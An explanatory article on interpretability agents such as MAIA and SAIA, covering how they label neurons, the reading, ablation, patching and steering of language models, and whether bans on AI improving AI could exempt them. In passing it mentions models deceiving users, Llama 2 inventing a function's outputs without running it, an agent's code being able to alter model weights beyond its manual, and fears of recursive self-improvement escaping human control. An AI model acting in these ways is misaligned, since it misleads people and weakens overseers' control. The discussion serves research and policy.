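# Interpretability agents that design and run experiments on neural networks, and whether bans on AI improving AI could exempt them

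## What interpretability agents study, and why bans on AI improving AI might catch them

An interpretability agent is an AI system that studies how another neural network works by running experiments on it. It forms a hypothesis about some part of the network, tests that hypothesis, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. Researchers call the network under study the target model, to distinguish it from the model that drives the agent.

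Interpretability agents try to explain what neural networks compute internally. People used to do nearly all of this work by hand, which is infeasible for networks with billions of parts. Studying only a model's outputs is a poor substitute, because a model can rely on a biased shortcut while answering well, or deceive its users, and its outputs may not reveal either.

### Weights, activations and neurons

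A language model such as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the old ones, mostly by multiplying them by numbers called weights and adding the results. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same whatever text the model processes.

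Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute as they process an input. They are specific to that input and are discarded when the run ends. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. For each token, it multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce one activation.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined a neuron in GPT-2 XL labelled "days of the week". The neuron's activation should rise above zero when the model processes "Friday" in "The shop closes on Friday", but not when it processes "The shop sells bread". The two runs use the same weights but produce different activations.

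### One-shot labelling

Training determines what each neuron in a network responds to, if anything, and researchers have to find out afterwards. Traditionally, they collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for what those inputs have in common. In 2022 a group at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, published MILAN, an automated procedure that writes descriptions of what neurons in image-processing networks respond to. The largest early attempt on a language model followed in May 2023, when a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023).

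GPT-4 first received some text with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron fires on. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) calls the model in this role the "explainer". GPT-4 then guessed the activations from the phrase alone. The phrase's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so a perfect phrase would score 1. The team calculated it over ten passages, five on which the neuron was highly active and five drawn at random.

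In this one-shot labelling, the labelling model gets a fixed set of results and explains them in a single pass, with no way to ask for another example. OpenAI acknowledged when it published the labels that most scored poorly, and GPT-4's were still worse than those people wrote. Labels for about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8, which means that they account for most of the neuron's strongest activity, according to GPT-4's simulation. Scores rose when the team had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise each label based on how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI hoped that models would one day form and test their own hypotheses, as human researchers do.

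### Why a label is only a correlation

Suppose every passage GPT-4 receives for the weekday neuron contains a phrase like "on Friday" or "on Tuesday". Sensible labels would include "days of the week", "a weekday after the word 'on'", and "certain words after 'on'". The passages don't show which label is correct, because the weekday and "on" always appear together.

In this case the label was both too broad and too narrow because it left out the preposition "on". Huang and colleagues found that the neuron also activates consistently on "Google" or "Facebook" when "on" comes before them, and that the weekdays it doesn't activate on are ones without "on" in front.

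They found such errors by looking for counterexamples to the labels of 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing things that fitted each label, and separately searched a large corpus for whatever activated the neuron. While 64% of the items that fitted a label activated the neuron, only 50% of the items that activated the neuron fitted the label. Within this top-scoring group, the original score didn't help predict which labels would do well on this harder test, as its correlation with performance was −0.1.

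Part of the problem is how the scoring method samples text. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring can detect the error only if "2001" appears in at least one of the five random passages. If a fraction *p* of all passages contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* for small *p*. For a string that occurs in one passage in a thousand, the scoring would miss the error about 199 times out of 200.

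Better sampling fixes that, but even a label that predicted every activation would leave out what the network does with the neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The network might use it to signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or to count sentences, and the neuron would activate on the same passages either way. Telling the two apart requires changing the activation while the model is running and seeing what happens to the output.

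Huang and colleagues did this too, with groups of neurons. GPT-2 XL completes "Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is" with "Thursday". If certain neurons encode the day, giving them the values they had for a prompt about Saturday should change the answer to "Sunday". Across a range of tasks, including ones about dates, places and verb tenses, neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels shifted the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Only labels about numbers beat random choice, and only modestly. Neurons chosen by measuring how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did far better, so the neurons did contain the information. But it was spread over hundreds of them, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

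GPT-2 XL is small and old, and Huang and colleagues warn against extending their numbers to other architectures. But in any model, researchers have to intervene on a neuron to learn what depends on its activity, because the examples that activate it show only what occurs alongside that activity.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Part of the trouble was that one neuron can help represent several unrelated properties. This happens because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many of them, which researchers call superposition. It may explain why one neuron responds to both weekdays and websites. Researchers therefore prefer to talk about features. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, that responds to a recognisable property of the input. A layer's activations at one token can be written as a list of numbers, **x**.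 A direction is another list of the same length that specifies how much to count each neuron.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from the activations of the first. Its training pushes it to rebuild each **x** as a weighted sum,

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

where each **d** is a direction and each *f* is the strength of that feature at this token. There are usually many more directions than neurons, but training also keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any one token. With luck, "Friday" in "on Friday" then switches on one feature for weekdays and another for words after "on", where the original neuron had mixed them.

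Features come without names as well, and researchers still name them much as OpenAI did in 2023. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model receives up to ten of the passages that activate a feature most, plus some that activate it less, and writes one sentence describing the feature. A second model then uses that sentence to predict whether the feature fires on new passages, including some chosen as near misses. This is a harder test than the 2023 score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise prompts a model to write a sentence or two, and to say so when the pattern is unclear.

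Such an admission may be rarer than it should be, judging by human readers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest on a single coordinate of a model's activations. They found a pattern in 80% of cases, and in 82% when the researchers used randomly chosen directions instead. They found one in only 14% of random sets of sentences, so they weren't seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that score highly along almost any direction tend to be close together in the model's internal space and therefore do resemble one another, but this resemblance is not evidence that the model uses the direction for anything.

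Tests that intervene on features support this. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports mismatches between features' automatic labels and the effects of steering with those features, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations during a run. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that features that look important by correlation are often only partly causal, and that the most selective features often aren't the ones that affect the output most.

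### From labelling to experimenting

A researcher who doubted the label "days of the week" would write a few sentences to try to disprove it. An agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools that let it do the same. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) writes, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Here the tools are small programs. One might run the target model on a sentence and return the neuron's activation, and another might overwrite an activation and return the altered output. The agent's model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next round.

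Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that follows a set order in every round. It analyses the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them, then proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. It stops when it gives a final hypothesis and requests nothing more. On the weekday neuron, a simplified round might go as follows:

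1. **Hypothesis.** The neuron responds to days of the week.
2. **Experiment.** Run the target model on "Friday is payday", "We meet on Friday" and "I saw it on Google".
3. **Result.** The neuron is active on "Friday" in the second sentence and on "Google" in the third, and inactive throughout the first.
4. **Revision.** The neuron responds to certain words after "on". Next, try place names after "on", and "Google" after other prepositions.

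Haklay and colleagues distinguish interpretability agents from older one-shot labelling, in which people decide in advance what evidence the model will get. An agent chooses which experiments to run. One example is MAIA, an agent for vision models that MIT researchers presented in 2024.

### The policy question

Interpretability agents are AIs that do research on AI, and some people want to slow or stop this kind of research. They fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. They warn that if this process runs fast enough, AI could advance faster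 than society can adapt, and people could lose control of it. They urge governments to develop ways to pace and constrain automated AI research. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes the blunter condition "No AIs improving other AIs".

Some of those who want limits also want AI to help with safety. Chan and colleagues name alignment (getting AI systems to share human aims) and safety research as a possible priority for governments to steer AI development towards. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, but it would also use interpretability to help produce honest, cooperative AIs and then put vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo wants their help because a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research, as he explains in 80,000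 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. After more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for tools to pace automated AI development, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed moving resources out of the riskiest automated research, partly into work that would make further automation safer.

A ban without an exemption would therefore prohibit research that some of the ban's supporters are counting on. But an exemption for whatever a company chooses to call safety research might allow much of what the ban is meant to prevent. Interpretability is hard to classify because it can serve safety research and also help people change models. OpenAI presented its 2023 labelling project as part of an effort to automate alignment research, and Huang and colleagues list model editing among the possible uses of a faithful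 explanation.

A simple rule would let agents describe a model but not change it. An agent could report that a neuron responds to words after "on", but it could not edit the weights that make the neuron do so. An edit affects every later run, while a report leaves the weights unchanged, and an inspector could in principle check this by comparing the weights before and after. But the rule works only if agents can describe a model without making any change that the law counts, and the "Wednesday" test already required someone to overwrite activations in a running model. The rule also assumes that describing a model well is separate from improving it, even when the description goes to an engineer or another AI system with permission to edit the weights.

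## How MAIA designs and runs an experiment

MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent) explains what neurons in image-processing networks respond to. It is close to the kind of agent that a "describe but don't change" rule would allow, because it experiments only by choosing which images to give the target model, and its tools don't overwrite activations or edit weights.

### The agent before MAIA

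MAIA's developers at MIT CSAIL had already built an agent that worked with text alone. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure how often such an agent gets the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer for real neurons, so they wrote more than 2,000 small functions to stand in for parts of a network. Some do arithmetic, some rearrange letters, and others imitate a neuron by scoring, from 0 to 1, how closely a word relates to a hidden concept. The agent can't see the code, so it can only try inputs and read the outputs before describing the function.

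In one case the hidden concept was road transport. With GPT-4 driving the agent, the investigation took four rounds:

| Round | Highest scores | Some words below 0.002 | Agent's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | dog, house | None yet |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | airplane, love | Something to do with transport |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking | Ground transport, specifically vehicles |
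| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine | Ground transport vehicles (final answer) |

This is nearly right but too broad, because trains are also ground transport and "train" scored only 0.13. The agent never followed up on that score.

In another case the agent chose a good experiment and then misread the results. The function returned 9.7 for low numbers and 0.7 for high ones, and the agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50 to find where the output dropped. The outputs were 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, so the drop was around 6, but the agent's final description put it between −6 and 0.

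The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Weaker models did worse, and Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs without running it.

Schwettmann and colleagues also compared the agent with one-shot labelling, in which GPT-4 wrote a description from a list of ten inputs and their outputs. They scored each description by whether another language model could use it to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. On the hidden-concept functions, the one-shot descriptions succeeded 89% of the time and the agent's 56%.

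The list gave one-shot labelling an advantage, because two of its ten words always related to the concept. The agent had to find such words itself, and it tended to start with everyday ones like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing if the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. When the agent received the same list and could then run its own experiments, it did as well as one-shot labelling on concepts and beat it by 92% to 74% on factual relations, such as a country and its capital. Experiments were most useful once the agent had good examples to start from, and MAIA has a tool that finds them.

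### MAIA's model and tools

MAIA, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The researchers didn't train it for the job. GPT-4V receives a manual for a small library of Python functions and a task, such as describing a particular neuron. It writes a list of hypotheses and a short program to test them, then revises both once it has the results.

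One part of the library, called System, connects to the target model. A program specifies a model, a layer and a neuron, and passes in some images. System runs the model on each image and returns the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image that highlights the region responsible and darkens the rest.

The other part, called Tools, helps MAIA find or make images and interpret what comes back:

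- `dataset_exemplars` finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most in a set of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing vision models. MAIA often starts here.
- `text2image` sends a written description to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and returns a picture.
- `edit_images` generates a picture and then has an editing model, InstructPix2Pix, change something in it. MAIA gets both versions and can compare the neuron's activation on each.
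- `describe_images` and `summarize_images` send results to a separate copy of GPT-4V that hasn't seen MAIA's hypotheses. The first describes the highlighted part of each image, and the second looks for what a set of images has in common.
- `log_experiment` saves activations, images and notes. MAIA can't use unsaved results in later rounds.

### From hypothesis to label

MIT CSAIL's news article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA first retrieved the photographs that activated the neuron most, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. The neuron might have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. These tend to appear together, as weekdays and "on" did for the neuron in GPT-2 XL.

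MAIA then generated and edited images to test each hypothesis separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the neuron's activation rose. A program for this kind of test might look like this:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    portraits = ["a man in a plain white shirt"] * 2
    changes = ["replace the collar with a bow tie",
               "make the man smile"]
    pictures, titles = tools.edit_images(portraits, changes)
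    scores, highlighted = system.neuron(pictures)
    notes = tools.describe_images(highlighted, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(scores, highlighted, titles, notes)
```

The program produces four pictures: two plain portraits, one edited to add a bow tie and one edited to add a smile. If the activation rises for the bow tie but not for the smile, neckwear remains a good hypothesis and facial expression looks doubtful. But the neuron may respond only to neckwear on adults, or only to neckwear on people. Rott Shaham and colleagues show MAIA testing such possibilities by generating one picture of a bow tie on a pet and another on a child.

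MAIA's instructions are to keep running experiments until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses. It then writes a description of the neuron and a short label. The description should be specific, so "dogs running on the grass" is better than "dog" if the neuron responds to dogs only when there is grass. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, MAIA should list them all, joined by "OR".

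### What MAIA leaves alone

Adding a bow tie to a picture changes the neuron's activation only by changing the network's input. MAIA doesn't set the activation directly or alter the weights, and the network processes the edited picture as it would any other.

Experiments on inputs can therefore establish what causes a neuron to fire, which a collection of photographs can't. But they don't show what the network does with the neuron's output, a criticism that Atkinson and Feucht make of both MAIA and OpenAI's 2023 labels.

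MAIA's programs could in principle change the target model's weights as well as run images through it, because the System object stores the loaded model as an attribute and nothing in the published manual would prevent a program from modifying it. MAIA works with inputs because its tools and instructions are about inputs. To be sure that such an agent only described models, a regulator would have to check what its programs can access as well as the instructions in its manual.

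### How good the descriptions are

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, trained to sort photographs into categories; DINO, trained on images without labels; and CLIP's image encoder, trained to match images with text. They compared MAIA with MILAN, the group's one-shot labeller from 2022, and with eight human interpretability researchers. The humans wrote programs with the same library as MAIA and labelled a quarter of the neurons. They typically took seven rounds of experiments per neuron, though one difficult neuron took 39.

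There was no answer key for these neurons, so the test was whether a label could predict activations on new images. For each neuron it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 read each label and wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the neuron strongly, and seven of unrelated images. With labels from MAIA, MILAN and a human, this made 42 descriptions.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 took one label at a time and chose, from all 42, the seven that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst.
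3. The image generator DALL-E 3 produced the pictures, and the researchers averaged the neuron's activation over each set of seven.

Pooling the descriptions helps expose incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, and one method labels it "trains". If another method's description mentions dogs, the pool will contain dog pictures. GPT-4 may choose these as poor fits for "trains", and the neuron will fire on them anyway, which shows that the label is incomplete. If no method's description mentions dogs, the pool may contain no dog pictures, in which case the test won't detect the mistake.

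Each cell in the table shows two average activations, the first for images that fitted the label and the second for images that didn't. A good label has a high first number and a low second one.

| Target model | MILAN (one-shot) | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 1.97 / −0.23 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

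(The paper prints MAIA's second number for DINO as 0.54, but its own layer-by-layer figures average to −0.22.)

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models. It roughly matched the experts on DINO and CLIP, and on ResNet-152 it scored a bit less than halfway from MILAN to the experts. The comparison with the experts is rough, because their averages cover only a quarter of the neurons.

Most of MAIA's advantage over MILAN came from the later layers, where neurons tend to respond to whole objects and other things that are easy to name. In the last group of ResNet-152 layers, images that fitted MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 7.10, against 5.41 for MILAN's. In the group before it, the average was 1.28 for both, and 2.59 for labels from human experts using the same tools as MAIA. So for many neurons, MAIA's extra experiments did little to improve its labels.

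Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, much as the group had done with functions in FIND. They used image-recognition software that finds whatever a text description specifies, so a "stripes" neuron fires when the software finds stripes. Some neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The software handles only fairly simple concepts, so these neurons are probably easier to describe than many real ones.

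Human judges saw the correct description alongside two candidates and chose the candidate closer to it. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human experts' 53% of the time.

### Where MAIA goes wrong

Many of MAIA's mistakes start with its image tools. When asked to remove an object, InstructPix2Pix might leave it in place, remove a different one, or alter much of the rest of the picture. Stable Diffusion has trouble with requests like "a flagpole without a flag". If the bow tie is still in the edited picture, MAIA could take a steady activation as evidence that the bow tie doesn't matter. The researchers told MAIA to request replacements instead, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie, which reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

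Giving MAIA a better image generator, DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion, raised its scores on two of the three models. The average activation on images that fitted MAIA's labels rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP, but fell slightly on DINO, from 1.98 to 1.88. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. But DALL-E 3 also made the test images, so part of the gain could come from MAIA experimenting with the same kind of image it was tested on.

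MAIA also tends to stop experimenting too early, which better images wouldn't fix. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any of the ImageNet photographs had. It then gave the neuron an overly specific label based on that one image, without checking whether a more general label would fit. The researchers call this confirmation bias, and they added the separate copy of GPT-4V to describe images partly because they wanted to limit this bias.

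MAIA's instructions may have contributed. They tell it to revise its hypotheses only when an image activates the neuron more strongly than in earlier experiments. But a weak activation often refutes a hypothesis. If a neuron supposedly responds to underwater scenes but activates only weakly on an image of a coral reef, that is a good reason to revise the label.

Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs a person to catch such mistakes, and that its failure to find a problem doesn't show that there is none. The second point matters when an agent like this is used to check a model for safety, because MAIA tests only the possibilities that GPT-4V generates, with pictures that an image generator can produce.

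### An agent that checks its own conclusions

MAIA can also study a model's final output. When the researchers used it to look for biases in ResNet-152, it found that the model was likely to misclassify black labradors, which suggests that the model had learned to associate the labrador label with yellow dogs. They also used MAIA to help make a dog classifier rely less on the background of the picture.

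Members of the group returned to the problem of bias with SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025). SAIA has much the same tools as MAIA and uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its driving model. It looks for attributes, such as a beach in the background of a bird photograph, that influence how confidently a vision model recognises something. Like MAIA, it changes only the images.

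SAIA differs by testing its conclusions on newly generated images. In one example, it concluded that a model recognises teddy bears more readily in educational settings. A separate language model then wrote descriptions of teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere, an image generator drew them, and the target model scored the pictures. If the two sets don't score differently enough, SAIA gets the results back and starts another round of experiments. In this case, the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs finished within two to four rounds, and the limit was ten.

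To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 vision models with known biases. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for some attribute, and gave a lower score if the attribute was missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of a MAIA-style agent that had the same tools and was driven by the same model. They also beat the best description from ten runs of that agent, so the improvement didn't come just from more attempts. But when GPT-4 compared descriptions with the correct answer for strongly biased models, it chose SAIA's only about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

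The largest difference came on a small extra test. Five models needed two attributes together, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. Another five models needed only one of two attributes. SAIA found both in one of these and the MAIA-style agent in none, probably because an agent tends to stop looking once it has found one sufficient attribute.

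SAIA also found biases in widely used models that, according to Li and colleagues, nobody had documented before. CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. YOLOv8, an object detector used in self-driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, which could be dangerous when someone crosses elsewhere. SAIA discovered this reliance without access to the model's internals.

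SAIA shares some of MAIA's weaknesses. It depends on the quality of generated images, and its descriptions were less accurate when a bias ran against common associations, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly when men wear the apron. Li and colleagues think the driving model's own expectations probably cause this lower accuracy by affecting which hypotheses it considers. Checking a conclusion against new images can show that a hypothesis is wrong, but the agent still has to come up with the right one.

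Researchers still use MAIA itself. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) used it to label visual concepts, including features from sparse autoencoders, with a shortened manual for vision-language models that run on a researcher's own computers. In 2024, such freely available models were much worse than GPT-4V at controlling the agent. The manual calls for small experiments, with one to three image descriptions or edits at a time. It also forbids the agent's programs to overwrite the System object, probably to stop weaker models from breaking the code. After 25 rounds, the software prompts the agent to conclude.

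## What reading, ablating, steering and editing do to a model

MAIA changes only the images it gives a network. Agents that study language models often also have tools that access the network's internals. Some only read its activations, some change them during a run, and some rewrite the weights.

Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

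In what follows, **h** is this list at one token and at one point between layers. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model is reading a French sentence, and

**h** = (4, 2)  **r** = (0.6, 0.8)

where **r** is a direction that represents "the text is in French". It has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

### Reading activations

To measure how much of the French direction **h** contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

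**h**·**r** = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4

This number is the projection of **h** onto **r**. While the model runs, software copies **h** and computes the projection separately, so the model's output stays the same.

Researchers first have to find **r**. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes **h** and estimates the probability that the text is French:

*p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the list **w** and the number *b* until *p* is close to 1 for French text and close to 0 for other text. If **w** equaled **r** and *b* were −2, the probe would give this sentence a probability of σ(2), or about 88%.

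A probe that does well on new text shows that **h** contains information about the language, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies French in the training examples, such as accented letters.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes **h** from the middle of the model and applies the conversion that the model itself applies only after the last layer:

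*p* = softmax(*W*ᵤ LN(**h**))

The logit lens rescales a layer's numbers with LN, uses the matrix *W*ᵤ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. If "chat", the French for "cat", already has a high probability halfway through the model, the middle layers have probably arrived at the French word. An unreadable result is weaker evidence that they haven't, because they may store the word in a form that later layers still have to convert. Haklay and colleagues include the logit lens among their agent's tools.

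A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads many features at once. In the basic design, the strength of feature *i* is

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ·**h** + *c*ᵢ)

where training sets the list **e**ᵢ and the number *c*ᵢ. Ideally, one of the few features above zero represents French. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a common test of this, in which a classifier has to identify an attribute such as a text's language from a small number of features.

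An autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four leading types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all common ones.

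Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the researchers compared normal autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. In some, the feature directions stayed at or near their random starting values throughout training. In others, the part that determines when each feature activates stayed random. The restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as the normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on how well automatic labels fitted the features and 0.69 against 0.72 on the test with a small number of features. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on whether researchers could use the features to make targeted changes to the model's answers.

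Directions that stay "near random" can still learn something. Korznikov and colleagues let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. A direction that moves that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature unrelated to its starting point. So the result shows that good scores on the standard tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses, but it doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless.

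### Changing the input

The next step up is to change the text and see how the reading changes. To test a French feature, a researcher or agent writes pairs of sentences that differ in language but not in topic, and averages the difference:

effect = average of [*f*(French version) − *f*(English version)]

If the feature is reliably stronger on the French versions, something about the change of language causes it to activate. The model processes both versions normally, as MAIA's networks did with edited pictures.

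Testing a label on new prompts can correct one that comes from reading alone. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 model that a one-shot labeller labelled as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology. The label left out that the text was in French. Their agent tests each hypothesis by writing 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. After a few rounds, all of its new labels mentioned informal French.

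Translating a sentence also changes its accents, word order and number of tokens, though. A Spanish version would help show whether the feature responds to French or to accented text in general, but the agent has to think of trying one. Even well-matched pairs don't show what the model uses the feature for.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what depends on the French direction, someone has to change **h** itself. Ablation removes the part of **h** that lies along **r**:

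**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**r**)**r**

In the example, the projection is 4, so

**h**′ = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new list contains nothing along **r**, since 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. The model continues its computation from (1.6, −1.2), and the researcher compares its output with that of a normal run. If the model replies in French in the normal run but in English after the change, its choice of language depends on this direction, at least for this input.

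Removing the direction at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write it back. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent whether statements are true, therefore ablates directions at every layer and every token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does the same across all 80 layers of a model, and also ablates a random direction as a control. In one half of the experiment, the random ablation changed the wording of 42 out of 50 responses but left the behaviour under study intact. Without the control, a researcher might have taken any change in the text as evidence about the chosen direction. Ablating the chosen direction removed most of the behaviour but not all of it.

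A null result is harder to interpret. If the model still replies in French, it may never have used the direction, or it may have a second way to track the language.

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. The replacement comes from a run on another input, which researchers often call the counterfactual prompt. The Saturday test on GPT-2 XL worked this way. Patching can replace the whole of **h** or only the part along one direction:

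**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**r**)**r** + (**h**₂·**r**)**r**

Here **h**₂ is the activation from the other run. If an English sentence gives **h**₂ = (3, −1), its projection onto **r** is 1, and patching that into the French run gives (1.6, −1.2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, −0.4). The French run's activation now has the English sentence's value along **r** and is otherwise unchanged. If the output switches to English, this value affects which language the model uses.

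Patching uses real activations, but it can combine them in ways that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) qualify. Replacing the first number of (0, 1) with the first number of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the natural range.

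They found such shifts in practice with three common techniques, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The shifts are often harmless because they don't affect the next layers' output. If a matrix *W* maps the part **v** added to the original activation **h** to zero, then *W*(**h** + **v**) = *W***h** and the layer's result doesn't change.

But an unnatural activation can also set off a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built artificial examples where this produced exactly the behaviour the researcher had predicted, but for the wrong reason. For example, a patch might make a model switch to English through a mechanism it doesn't normally use to choose its language. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known answers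 to check them against. Grant and colleagues kept patched activations closer to natural ones, without losing accuracy, by adding a penalty when training the patching method, but they consider this only a first step.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

**h**′ = **h** + *a***r**

With *a* = 2, the example becomes (4, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.2, 3.6), and the projection onto **r** rises from 4 to 6. Software usually repeats the addition at each token while the model writes its reply. A negative *a* lowers the projection.

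Researchers usually compute **r** by averaging the model's activations over French text, subtracting the average over English text, and scaling the result to length 1. They can also use a probe's **w** or the direction of an SAE feature. If steering makes the model answer English questions in French, adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation instead tests whether the behaviour needs the direction.

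Steering often fails. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested steering on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. It worked best when the pairs of examples used to build the vector all differed in roughly the same direction. The vector is the average of those differences, so when their directions varied, it matched none of them well.

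The steering strength, *a*, also matters. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts such as using emojis or sounding like a caring friend. The concept didn't appear when *a* was too low, and the text became incoherent when it was too high, in one example turning into a string of emojis. Only 11–23% of the responses were successful, depending on the model and the method. These rates include many strengths that were plainly too low or too high, so tuning the strength would give better results. But the right strength varied a lot between concepts, and one that worked for one concept could ruin the responses for another.

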